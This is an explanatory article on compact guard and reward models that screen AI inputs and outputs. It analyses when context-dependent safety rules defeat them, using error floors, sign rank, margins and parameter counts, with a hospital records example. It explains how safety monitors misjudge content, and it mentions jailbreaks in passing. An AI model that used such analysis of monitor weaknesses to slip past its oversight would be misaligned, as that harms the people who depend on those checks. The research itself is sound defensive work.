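# Context-dependent safety rules and the capacity of compact guard and reward models

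## What are guard and reward models, and when does a safety rule depend on context?

A guard model is a program, usually a language model with extra training, that checks whether a piece of text breaks a safety policy. The text may be a user's prompt, a chatbot's response, or a description of an action an AI agent is about to take. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. Developers use that number to train another model or to pick the best of its outputs. Both kinds of model work alongside a main model and are often much smaller.

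A small model is enough for many safety rules because the content alone determines the verdict. Instructions for building a pipe bomb, for example, violate nearly any chatbot's policy, no matter who asks for them. Other rules are context-dependent, meaning that the same content is allowed in one context and forbidden in another. A hospital may show a patient's blood test to the nurse who looks after him but not to a nurse who doesn't, even though the text is identical. A small model can fail at such a rule because of its size, or for reasons that would also make a larger model fail.

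### What goes in and what comes out

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an article the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis produced with the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes the usual arrangement of an input guard and an output guard. The input guard reads the prompt first and can stop a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training) before the main model uses any computation on it. The output guard reads the response and can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. Some products run only one of the two.

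The verdict takes several forms. Qwen3Guard, a family of guards from the Chinese developer Qwen, gives one of three labels (safe, controversial or unsafe) and names a category of harm, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Shieldstral, a guard from the French company Mistral AI, gives a score instead. Its input contains a yes-or-no question followed by the content to be judged, and the network produces a raw value z for each of the two possible answers. The score, as *Shieldstral* (2026) defines it, is

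s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes.

A reward model usually has a similar build. In the common design that *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) reads the prompt and the response as one sequence. The network's last layer holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each token, a token being a word or part of one. A linear layer takes the vector at the final token and turns it into the reward. Training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) sets out, the probability that response A beats response B on prompt x is

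P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring one a probability of about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response leaves them unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero above which a response is safe, and anyone using a reward model as a guard has to choose the threshold separately.

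### Why they are small, and how small

A guard adds delay and cost to every request it screens without giving users a new feature. The delay is hardest to hide when the guard screens outputs, because the product may have to hold back finished text until the guard has checked it. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for practitioners, Roitman (2026) estimates that a decision typically takes a text-generating model roughly 0.5 to 5 seconds and a specialised model roughly 10 to 70 milliseconds on comparable hardware. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) measured speed on one type of graphics processor, where a compact guard took 0.019 seconds per request and WildGuard, an older guard with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), took 0.744 seconds.

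Much of the gap arises because a guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict runs the whole network once for every token. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) estimates that the ratio of the reasoning guard's compute to the single-pass guard's is at least (T + 1) × (size of the reasoning guard / size of the single-pass guard), where T is the number of tokens the reasoning guard writes. If T is around a hundred and the reasoning guard is three times the size, the ratio is about 300. Na estimates that the single-pass guard uses roughly a hundredth of the compute in practice.

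Cost often determines whether a safety filter runs on every call or only on a sample, according to Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, written for ROOST, a non-profit that supplies open safety tools. Cost also limits checking at large companies. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm, then passes only the content they flag to a slower model that reasons about the policy. Even so, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computation in some of OpenAI's launches.

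Reward models add computation during the main model's training, when they have to score a great many sampled responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's early work on instruction-following models, used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for main models of every size. A 175-billion-parameter version might have fit the preference data better, but its training was less stable and it needed far more computation.

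In practice, "compact" models have about 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest are encoders, which read the whole text at once and give a verdict without writing anything. The guard in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) has 0.3 billion parameters, and Na's has 0.395 billion. PolicyLM, a guard for live chat, has 1.7 billion (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*). Shieldstral has 3 billion and fits on one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion, and so do the eight reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

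Some developers choose to build larger guard and reward models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model.

### Fixed taxonomies and runtime policies

A guard with a fixed taxonomy uses harm categories that it learned in training and that nobody can change at the time of use. According to OpenAI, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The classifier is not given the policy, so it must infer the rule from the examples, and changing the policy means retraining it.

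One of Qwen3Guard's nine categories covers the unauthorised disclosure of personal information, including medical records. Whether a disclosure is authorised depends on the people involved, and the text of the record does not show this. Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" label for content whose harm may depend on context. To create it, the Qwen team trained stricter and looser versions of the classifier on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, then marked the texts on which the versions disagreed. An operator can treat all controversial content as safe or all of it as unsafe, but that choice applies to the whole product, so it cannot distinguish a nurse who is authorised to see a record from one who is not.

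A runtime policy is text that the operator gives the guard together with the content. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy and the content as two inputs. Shieldstral takes an instruction about strictness, a question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the content. An operator can change the rule by editing a sentence. Ponak reports that the vast majority of open safety models released to developers in 2026 work in a similar way.

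OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform the more flexible gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons directly from a written policy supplied at runtime. That policy contains only the rule, so the guard must get the facts the rule applies to, such as who is asking, some other way.

### Three kinds of context-dependent rule

Suppose hospital staff can ask an assistant for patient records. Before the assistant shows a record, a guard model allows or blocks the disclosure. The basic rule is that a nurse may open the records of patients in her care.

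This is a pair rule, meaning that the verdict depends on the combination of two entities, here the nurse and the record. A permission matrix gives the verdict for every pair, with one row per requester and one column per item.

| | Mr Dunn's record | Ms Evans's record | Mr Flynn's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse Baker | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| Nurse Cole | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
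| Nurse Grant | allowed | allowed | forbidden |

Each nurse may open two of the three records, and each record is open to two of the three nurses. The nurses are equally trusted and the records equally sensitive, so knowing only the nurse or only the record doesn't help determine whether access is allowed. Privacy scholars have a broader theory of such cases, called contextual integrity, which holds that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it and whom it concerns.

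Another kind of rule has conditions or exceptions. A conditional rule adds a requirement when a stated condition holds. For example, if a record contains psychiatric notes, the nurse also needs the patient's written consent. An exception rule waives or replaces another rule in stated circumstances. In an emergency, for instance, any nurse on duty may open any record, provided she enters a reason. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for guards with runtime policies, tests both types. These rules are difficult to apply because they interact. Nurse Grant may not normally open Mr Flynn's record, but if he collapses while she is on duty, she may open it as long as she enters a reason. A guard that applies only the original prohibition will block her in an emergency even when she has entered a reason, and a guard that applies the exception without checking for a reason will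 allow access when she has not entered one.

The remaining kind is a rule that differs between deployments. The hospital might run the same assistant on its wards and in an app for patients, and let it state maximum morphine doses only on the wards. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* points out that content suitable for a cybersecurity research tool can be harmful on a mental-health platform. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. Refund offers are on no standard list of harms, but that airline needed to block them. OpenAI published ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), so that developers can apply stricter rules to a service for teenagers without a new guard.

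### Five reasons for a wrong verdict

Suppose the hospital's guard model blocks Nurse Baker from Mr Dunn's record, which she is entitled to see. At least five faults could have caused the mistake.

The context may be missing from the input. If the guard receives the record and nothing about the person asking, it cannot tell Baker from Cole. *Shieldstral* observes that most existing guards give the same label regardless of who is asking or why. Adding Baker's name is not enough, because the guard also needs to know which patients she looks after, either from the input or from its training.

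Some systems encode the nurse and the record separately, as one vector each, and then compare the two vectors. These vectors may have too few dimensions. If the matrix of correct verdicts is complicated enough, no choice of vectors with so few dimensions gives the right verdict for every pair of nurse and record.

If nobody supplies the list of care assignments with each request, the network has to store it in its parameters, which may be too small to hold it. For a hospital with 2,000 staff and 50,000 records, a table with one cell for each pairing of a staff member and a record has 100 million cells. If a simple pattern generates the cells, such as "nurses see the patients on their own ward", the network can store a short description instead. Without any pattern, it has to memorise each cell separately.

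Even when every fact is in the input, the network may have too few steps of computation to reach the verdict, which requires a chain of inferences such as finding the care team, checking for an emergency and checking for the reason. A network that answers in a single pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps it can perform. Writing out intermediate reasoning adds steps, but Na found no benefit from it on ordinary safety benchmarks. The comparison used the F1 score, which runs to 100, rewards catching harmful text and penalises false alarms. The same 1.24-billion-parameter model scored 81.35 with written reasoning and 81.42 without. However, those benchmarks mostly require a single judgement, such as whether a text is harmful, and Na allows that they may be too easy for reasoning to help, so the result is weak evidence about chains of exceptions.

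A guard may also fail because training taught it the wrong rule, even though the input is complete and the network is large enough. For example, if nearly every medical record in the training examples was labeled "privacy violation", the guard may have learned to block medical records. This fault can go unnoticed for a long time because, as Ponak warns, a model can score well on a benchmark when its built-in judgment happens to match the operator's rules, and then fail where the two differ. Better training data can fix this without a larger network. Mistral AI trained Shieldstral partly on pairs in which the same text appears with two different questions, one answered yes and the other no, so the model could not predict the label from the text alone.

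Having too few dimensions, too few parameters or too few steps limits a model's capacity, which is the range of rules it can represent. A larger network or a different design can fix these three faults. Missing context and mistaken training are different problems, and a hospital that bought a bigger guard to solve either would probably waste its money. All five faults can produce the same wrong verdict, so a benchmark score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

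### The error floor

For missing context, a short calculation shows how much error must remain. Take a text that is allowed in 70% of the contexts in which it turns up and forbidden in the other 30%. A guard that sees only the text receives the same input every time. If it always allows the text, it is wrong in 30% of cases, and if it always blocks the text, it is wrong in 70%. Tossing a coin does not help. If the guard allows the text with probability q, its error rate is

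0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.4q,

which is smallest at q = 1, where it equals 0.3. This 30% is the error floor: the error that remains for a model of any size because the input lacks what the verdict depends on. The argument never mentions parameters, layers or training data, so it holds for a guard with a trillion parameters as much as for one with 300 million. It holds for a human reviewer who reads only the text, too.

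If a text x is allowed in a share p(x) of its contexts, its floor is the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x). The floor for a stream of requests is the average of these values. If one request in five is like the text above and the rest can be judged from their content alone, the floor is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%.

Extra context lowers the error floor only if it helps determine the verdict. Suppose all nine cells of the hospital's matrix are equally likely. A guard given only the record has a floor of one third, because each record is forbidden to one of the three nurses. Adding that the person asking is a nurse doesn't change the floor, because all three are nurses. Adding the person's name and the care list lowers it to zero, so any remaining error comes from something other than missing context.

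The floor also depends on the mix of contexts. If a benchmark shows each text in equal numbers of allowed and forbidden contexts, the floor is 50% for a guard that doesn't see the context, and even the largest model available would do no better than chance. Intruders also change the mix. If most of the people who ask for Mr Dunn's record have no legitimate reason to see it, a guard that always allows the record will be wrong most of the time.

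The verdict with the fewest errors may not be the one a hospital wants. If a wrongful disclosure does ten times the harm of a wrongful refusal, always allowing the 70/30 text does an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units of harm per request, while always blocking it does 0.7. Blocking does less harm whenever a wrongful disclosure is more than 7/3 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. A guard tuned to block this text refuses the seven in ten requests that are legitimate, but that may be the best available setting given the guard's input.

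## Can a score that treats two entities separately express a rule about the pair?

If the hospital guard's input names the nurse and the record, and its training data covered every care assignment, the error floor is zero. The guard can still make errors because of how it combines the nurse with the record. One simple design gives each nurse and each record a number and adds the two. No choice of numbers lets this design follow the care assignments, and an example with two nurses and two records is enough to prove it. A score built from products can express any permission matrix if each nurse and each record has a long enough list of numbers. The length needed depends on the pattern of the permissions, and many orderly rules need only a short list.

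### Four cells that no sum can fit

For example, a rule might let Nurse Baker open only Mr Dunn's record and Nurse Cole open only Ms Evans's. An additive score adds one number for the nurse to one for the record, with no term for the pair. A system that adds a trust rating for the user to a sensitivity rating for the document uses an additive score.

Write B, C, D and E for the four numbers, and let the guard allow a disclosure when the sum exceeds a threshold t. To get all four cells right, the numbers must satisfy

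B + D > t (Baker may open Dunn's record),

C + E > t (Cole may open Evans's record),

B + E ≤ t (Baker may not open Evans's record),

C + D ≤ t (Cole may not open Dunn's record).

Adding the two inequalities for the allowed cells gives B + C + D + E > 2t, while adding the two for the forbidden cells gives B + C + D + E ≤ 2t. These contradict each other, so every additive score gets at least one cell wrong. An additive score can get three of the four cells right. For example, with B = 0, C = 1, D = 1, E = 0 and t = 0.5, the only mistake is that Cole can open Dunn's record.

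A bigger model does not help. A trillion-parameter network could compute Cole's number from her whole personnel file, but if its input doesn't include the record, its output is still the single number C, and the proof applies. Passing the sum through an increasing function such as σ does not help either, because it only changes the threshold.

An additive score can express a system of clearance levels. If Baker's number is at least as high as Cole's, Baker can open everything that Cole can. Care assignments don't follow this pattern. In the matrix of three nurses and three records, for any two nurses, each may open a record that the other may not. An additive score can therefore get at most one nurse's row entirely right, and the best one gets seven of the nine cells right.

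These errors are easy to miss in a large matrix. Under the rule "each person may see only their own record", an additive score again gets at most one row entirely right. For 1,000 people the matrix has a million cells, and the best additive score is right in 99.9% of them but denies 999 people access to their own records.

### From products to sign rank

Multiplying the two numbers instead gets all four cells right. Baker and Dunn get +1, Cole and Evans get −1, and a disclosure is allowed when the product is positive. The product is +1 for the two matched pairs and −1 for the other two. Each nurse and each record still has only one number, but the effect of the record's number now depends on the nurse.

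One number per entity is not enough to reproduce the nine-cell matrix. It would give any two nurses either the same verdict on every record or opposite verdicts on every record. But Baker and Cole get the same verdict on Mr Flynn's record and opposite verdicts on the other two.

Two numbers for each nurse and two for each record are enough to express this rule. Each pair of numbers can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, and the inner product of two arrows (multiply the matching entries, then add) is positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Suppose all the arrows have length 1, the three records' arrows point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and each nurse's arrow points directly away from the record she may not open. The inner product is then −1 for the forbidden record and +0.5 for each allowed one.

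A permission matrix can be written with +1 in every allowed cell and −1 in every forbidden cell. Its sign rank is the smallest dimension d in which each requester i can have a vector u_i, and each item j a vector v_j, such that the inner product of u_i and v_j has the sign in cell (i, j). Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sign rank versus VC dimension*, define it equivalently as the lowest rank of any real matrix with the same signs. The additive score is a special case in two dimensions, since B + D − t is the inner product of (B − t, 1) and (1, D). It is limited because it fixes one entry of each vector at 1.

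Separate encoding gives the requester and the item one vector each. If the system compares the vectors by their inner product, the sign rank is the exact minimum number of dimensions needed to get every verdict right. With fewer, at least one verdict is wrong, however large the networks are and however long they train. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that giving each requester a separate threshold lowers this minimum by at most one. In their proof, subtracting each requester's threshold from that requester's scores sets every threshold to zero and raises the rank of the score matrix by at most one.

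### How many dimensions a rule needs

The own-record rule looks as if it should get harder as people join, but three dimensions are enough for any number of them. Number the people from 1 to N. Give person i the vector (1/4 − i², 2i, −1) and record j the vector (1, j, j²). Their inner product is

1/4 − i² + 2ij − j² = 1/4 − (i − j)²,

which is 1/4 for a person's own record and −3/4 or lower for anyone else's.

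Two dimensions are too few to express the own-record rule for four or more people. Alon and colleagues prove this by treating each person as an arrow from the centre of a plane and each record as a line through the centre, with "allowed" on one side and "forbidden" on the other. Four lines cut the plane into eight sectors, and a person's verdicts depend only on which sector their arrow lies in. Crossing a line changes one verdict, so two sectors differ by as many verdicts as there are steps between them around the ring. Under the own-record rule, any two people differ on exactly two records, so their sectors must be two steps apart. In a ring of eight sectors, not even three people can all be two steps apart from one another.

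The three-dimensional formula is a special case of a construction that Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl published in 1985. Suppose each row of the matrix has at most k marked cells, where "marked" means allowed in a table of mostly refusals, or forbidden in a table of mostly permissions. Then 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of columns. The construction places the items at points along a line and gives each requester a curve that is above zero at the marked points and below zero at all the others. The curve needs to cross zero at most 2k times, so a polynomial of degree 2k is enough. Its 2k + 1 coefficients become the requester's vector, and the item at point t gets the vector (1, t, t², …, t^2k). If each nurse has at most 20 patients among 50,000 records, 41 dimensions are therefore enough. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues,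 2026) notes that a matrix with at least 3k + 1 columns that contains every possible row with k marks has a sign rank of at least 2k + 1, so the number of dimensions cannot be lowered in general.

A row can also have many marks and still be easy to represent. Suppose managers may open the files of everyone below them in an organisation chart. The head of a large firm can then open nearly every file, so counting marks gives a useless bound. *Compact Geometric Representations of Hierarchies* (Gokhale, Indyk and colleagues, 2026) proves that three dimensions are enough for a chart of any size and depth, provided that everyone has one manager. To see why, imagine a walk through the chart, branch by branch, that records the time it enters and leaves each person's branch. If the walk enters a manager's branch at time s and leaves it at time f, the people below that manager are exactly those whose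 entry time x lies between s and f. The expression (f − x)(x − s) is positive for those people and nobody else. It is a quadratic in x, so three numbers per person are enough to compute it. Each additional reporting line that the chart does not already imply adds at most one dimension. If the extra lines can connect any two people, provided they form no loops, the dimension can grow in proportion to the number of people.

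Most N by N matrices have no pattern, and Alon, Frankl and Rödl showed that they need a dimension proportional to N. There are 2^(N²) ways to fill an N by N table with verdicts, but at most 2^(c·d·N·log(N/d)) of those tables have sign rank d or less, where c is a constant. Unless d grows in proportion to N, this is a vanishing share of the total. If a hospital assigned each permission by coin toss, the vectors would be roughly as long as the rows of the table they were meant to replace.

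The counting argument shows that hard matrices are common without identifying one. Jürgen Forster supplied a test in 2002: the sign rank of an N by N matrix is at least N divided by its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The standard example is a Hadamard matrix, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. With four columns, the rows could be

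(+, +, +, +), (+, −, +, −), (+, +, −, −) and (+, −, −, +).

The spectral norm of an N × N Hadamard matrix is √N, so its sign rank is at least √N. For 1,024 requesters and 1,024 items, a permission table with this pattern needs vectors of at least 32 dimensions. Few organisations would probably want such permissions, so the bound is mainly useful as proof that some tables are too complex for short vectors.

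An organisation usually has no easy way to find the sign rank of an untidy table. Alon and colleagues report that a computer can quickly check whether a sign rank is at most 2, but that checking whether it is at most 3 is NP-hard, which means nobody expects an efficient method that works in every case. In practice, the organisation can either find structure in the rule, such as few marks per row or a hierarchy, or train vectors and see whether they fit the table.

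### When two easy rules make a hard one

Combining two rules can take many more dimensions than either rule needs alone. Suppose a disclosure has to pass two checks, one on the nurse's ward and one on her training, and each check alone fits in about d dimensions. Bun and Juvekar (2026), in *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection*, construct cases in which the combined rule "pass both" needs a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with d.

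Let r and s be the scores on the two checks, positive for a pass, and suppose we want one polynomial in r and s that is positive only when both are positive. The difficulty appears when both scores are near zero, where the terms of lowest degree outweigh all the others. If that degree is even, changing the signs of both r and s leaves the value unchanged, so a case that passes both checks gets the same verdict as one that fails both. If it is odd, the change reverses the sign of the value, so a case that passes only the ward check and one that passes only the training check get opposite verdicts, although the guard should refuse both. Bun and Juvekar prove that the average behaviour of any single inner-product score resembles a polynomial closely enough to have the same problem. The scores near zero have to be exponentially small, and a version of Forster's argument then gives an exponential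 lower bound on the dimension.

The matrices in the theorem have a number of rows exponential in d², so the theorem doesn't predict what a hospital with two checks would need. The exponential requirement comes from forcing both checks into a single comparison. A system can easily avoid this by computing the two scores separately and having ordinary code refuse unless both are positive, which takes about 2d numbers per entity.

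Sign rank also requires every cell to be correct. Bun and Juvekar give matrices that need exponentially many dimensions for a perfect fit but only 2d + 1 if the score may be wrong up to a third of the time. A guard with that error rate would be useless, but the gap is a reason not to treat a high sign rank as proof that short vectors must do badly on average.

### The margin

The three-dimensional vectors for the own-record rule are correct in theory but almost unusable in a computer. Networks that compare vectors usually scale them to length 1 first. The vectors for person 1,000 and record 1,000 each have a length of about a million, so scaling reduces their inner product from 1/4 to about 0.00000000000025, which is so small that a tiny rounding error could turn the permission into a refusal.

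The margin measures this fragility. An arrangement of unit-length vectors has margin m if every allowed cell scores at least m and every forbidden cell scores −m or less. Moving any one vector by less than m then cannot change a verdict.

Spacing the people equally between −1 and 1, instead of placing them at 1, 2, 3 and so on, improves the margin a little. The analysis by Bangachev and colleagues then guarantees a margin of about 0.2/N² in three dimensions. For 1,000 people that is 0.0000002, still far below the precision of the 16-bit numbers that many networks use, which carry about three significant digits. Other arrangements may do better, but in three dimensions the margin must still shrink as N grows. A bound from Weller's group caps it at 1/(N^(1/3) − 1), which is 0.11 for 1,000 people and 0.01 for a million. With no restriction on the dimension, the best margin is N/(3N − 4), which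 stays just above one third however large N becomes.

A low sign rank therefore does not guarantee a robust classifier. *Sign-Rank of k-Hamming Distance is Constant* (2025) makes the same point about matrices in general, noting that some with a sign rank of 3 have a best possible margin that shrinks as a power of 1/N, even with unlimited dimensions. For the own-record rule, however, extra dimensions restore the margin.

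The main theorem of Bangachev and colleagues shows that if the best margin in any dimension is m, then a dimension of order log(n)/m² achieves nearly the same margin, where n is the smaller of the number of requesters and the number of items. When each row has k marked cells, the best margin is at least about 1/(2√k), so a dimension of order k log n is enough. They also prove a matching lower bound of order k log(n/k) for the matrix of all possible rows with k marks. For the own-record rule, k is 1, so the dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of people.

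The proof starts from the best vectors in a space of any dimension and randomly projects the items' vectors into a space of lower dimension. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that some such projection nearly preserves the lengths of any finite set of vectors, and the dimension needed grows with the logarithm of the size of the set. For each requester, the projection must nearly preserve the lengths of the weighted averages of the items' vectors, after the vectors of forbidden items are reversed. A requester vector with margin m exists exactly when every such average has length at least m, because the shortest average then points in a direction that works. There are infinitely many weighted averages, but each is close to an unweighted average of about 1/m² of the vectors, with repeats allowed. The number of these unweighted averages is at most (2n)^T, where T is of order 1/m², and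 its logarithm is of order log(n)/m².

Suppose each nurse in the hospital with 2,000 staff and 50,000 records has 20 patients. Getting the sign of every score right requires at most 41 dimensions. Achieving a margin of about 0.11 requires on the order of 20 × ln 2,000, or roughly 150, dimensions, multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. Vectors in current text-search systems often have between 1,000 and 4,000 entries, so dimension is unlikely to stop a well-trained system from learning care assignments of this kind.

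### The link to communication

Sign rank also measures how much two people must communicate to reach a verdict, which explains why it ignores the margin. Suppose Alice knows who the requester is, Bob knows which record the requester wants, and each can toss coins in private. They must exchange as few bits as possible and, for every pair, announce the right verdict with probability above one half, by any amount. Paturi and Simon (1986) introduced this unbounded-error model and proved that the minimum number of bits is within a constant of the base-2 logarithm of the sign rank.

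A low dimension d allows a short message. Alice picks one entry of the requester's vector at random, with probability proportional to its size, and sends its position and sign. Bob looks up the same entry in the record's vector, multiplies it by Alice's sign, and biases a coin by the result. On average the bias has the same sign as the inner product, so the coin is more likely to give the right verdict. Sending the position takes about log₂ d bits.

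"Unbounded error" means that the advantage over a coin toss can be arbitrarily small. For the own-record rule, Alice needs only a few bits for any number of people, but her answer may be right only slightly more than half the time, so the theorem does not guarantee a reliable verdict from so few bits. The theorem also requires the coins to be private. Alon and colleagues note that if Alice and Bob could see the same coins, two bits would be enough for every matrix, and the number of bits would give no information about the rule.

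### What happened when researchers trained the vectors

Even when a theorem proves that suitable vectors exist, training may not find them. Weller and colleagues tested this on document search, with queries in place of requesters and relevance in place of permission.

Their "free embedding" experiment removed language altogether. Each query and each document was simply a vector, and the training procedure adjusted the vectors directly on the answers that the test would check. Every pair of documents was the correct result for one query, so n documents came with n(n − 1)/2 queries. For each dimension d, the researchers added documents one at a time until training no longer reached 100% accuracy. The breaking points closely followed the curve

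n ≈ −10.5 + 4.03d + 0.052d² + 0.0037d³.

Extending the curve to the sizes that search systems use gives a limit of about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096. Weller and colleagues called this the best case, because a real model cannot train on the test answers and must also handle language.

But it was not the best case. Each query has two correct documents, so k is 2, and by the 1985 construction five dimensions are enough for any number of documents. The fitted curve puts the breaking point for five dimensions at about 11 documents. Bangachev and colleagues traced the gap to the training objective. Weller's group had used InfoNCE, a loss that rewards scoring a correct document above the others. Bangachev's group reran the task with a sigmoid loss, which classifies each query–document pair separately as correct or incorrect. Within 100,000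 training steps, this produced vectors with a positive margin in close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents, whereas InfoNCE again needed more dimensions as the number of documents grew. They suggest this may be because the sigmoid loss is lowest exactly at arrangements with a margin, and InfoNCE is not. A developer who saw only the InfoNCE results would have used longer vectors to fix a problem caused by the training loss.

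Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, a test in ordinary language. Its documents describe invented people and the things they like, and its queries ask who likes a given thing. The full version has 50,000 documents and 1,000 queries, each with two correct answers drawn from the same 46 people. The leading embedding models of 2025, with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents among their top 100 results. On a small version with only the 46 relevant documents, none reliably found both answers in the top 20.

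Accuracy rose with dimension, which fits the idea that short vectors are a handicap. But free vectors solved the 46-document version in 12 dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions cannot explain why models with thousands of them failed. Training one model on similar examples raised the share of correct documents it ranked in the top ten from nearly zero to only 2.8%, so unfamiliar material was not the main cause either. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the real models fell well short of what their dimensions allow.

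Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model from Google, read all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt and answered every query correctly. The best embedding model put fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two results. The task is therefore easy for a model that reads queries and documents together, but Gemini was probably also much larger than the embedding models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of joint reading.

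### Which guards the bounds cover

The dimension bounds apply to a guard that encodes the requester and the item separately and compares the two vectors by their inner product. They also apply to a guard that encodes a policy and a text this way, with policies as the rows of the matrix and texts as the columns. They do not apply when one network processes both inputs together.

The own-record rule shows how joint encoding escapes. Suppose a network receives the requester's number i and the record's number j and computes

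1/2 − max(i − j, 0) − max(j − i, 0).

The result is 1/2 when the numbers match and −1/2 or lower when they differ. Each "max" is a single standard unit, so two units express the rule for any N, provided the network can represent the numbers precisely enough. Separate encoders can't do this because neither has both i and j, so neither can subtract one from the other.

Most published guards process the policy or harm categories together with the text, and separate encoding seems to be rare. The compact guard from Zaratiana and colleagues puts the harm category names and the text into one sequence, where every token can attend to every other. Each category's vector therefore already reflects the text when the network scores it, so the vector's dimension does not limit the sign rank. The guard in *LPG* (2026) takes the content with a list of policy items, identifies the relevant ones, and names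 any that the content violates. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard also process policy and content together.

The amount of computation explains much of the difference between guards and search engines. Comparing each of 2,000 staff with each of 50,000 records takes 52,000 runs with separate encoders, plus simple arithmetic on the stored vectors. A joint network would have to run 100 million times. This difference matters to a search engine whenever the collection is large, but a guard that checks one request needs only one run. The bounds would matter to a developer who stored a vector for each policy or user to save time, or who relied on embedding search to keep forbidden documents out of a chatbot's context.

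Joint encoding removes only the limit on dimension. A joint network can still have too few parameters or too few steps of computation.

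## How many parameters does a table of permissions take to store?

A joint network must store the care list in its parameters unless each request includes the list. A simple count gives the minimum number of parameters this requires, regardless of the architecture or the quality of training.

### Counting the settings

Suppose a guard has W parameters and the computer stores each one in b bits. Each bit has two possible values, so the parameters together have 2^(bW) possible settings. A setting fixes the guard's verdict for every pair of requester and record, which means that the guard can produce at most 2^(bW) different permission matrices. But there are 2^N ways to fill a matrix of N cells with yes or no. If bW is smaller than N, there are more matrices than settings, and some matrices are out of reach. A guard that can store any matrix at all therefore needs

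bW ≥ N.

A guard just 10 bits short of this, with bW = N − 10, can reproduce at most one matrix in 1,024. Allowing a few mistakes doesn't help much. If the guard may get 1% of the cells wrong, each setting of its parameters also covers the matrices that differ from its own in up to 1% of cells. There are only about 2^(0.08N) of those, so the guard still needs 92% of the bits. If it may get 10% of the cells wrong, it needs 53%.

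Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved a version of this bound for networks in which both the wiring and the parameters can vary. Specifying the wiring adds a term of order W log W to the number of bits. A finished guard has fixed wiring, so this term disappears.

Computers usually store each parameter in 8 to 32 bits, but experiments on stored facts suggest that trained networks use only about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a patternless matrix for 1,000 requesters and 1,000 records, with a million cells, takes about 500,000 parameters, far fewer than the 300 million in the smallest guards. A matrix for a million requesters and a million records has a trillion cells and takes about 500 billion parameters, more than sixty times as many as the largest compact guard has. The hospital's 100 million permissions would take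 about 50 million parameters even if they had been assigned at random, which is well below the size of the smallest guards.

### Irregularity is what costs capacity

Few organisations assign permissions at random. Suppose the person's role and the record's type decide every case in the million-by-million matrix, and there are 20 roles and 50 types. The guard then has to store each person's role, which takes log₂ 20 or about 4.3 bits, and each record's type, which takes log₂ 50 or about 5.6 bits. It also needs a table of 20 × 50 = 1,000 verdicts. The total is about 10 million bits, so 5 million parameters are enough, rather than 500 billion. If each request already states the role and type, the guard only has to store the 1,000 verdicts.

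Personal exceptions add little to this total. Identifying one cell out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, so 10,000 exceptions add at most 400,000 bits, or 4%.

A matrix with few permissions also takes few parameters to store, even without roles. If each of the hospital's 2,000 staff has 20 patients, picked at random from the 50,000, specifying one person's patients takes about 251 bits, and specifying everyone's takes about 500,000. That is 250,000 parameters, compared with 50 million for the coin-toss matrix.

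Dependence on context does not by itself require many parameters. Under the own-record rule, every verdict depends on who is asking, and a million people produce a table of a trillion cells, yet a network needs only two units to compute it. A blocklist of records that nobody may open doesn't depend on the requester at all, but if it covers an arbitrary half of a million records, the guard needs a million bits to store it. A developer can judge whether a rule will fit by the length of its shortest complete description, but the number of cells can be a very misleading guide to that length.

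### How many bits one parameter holds

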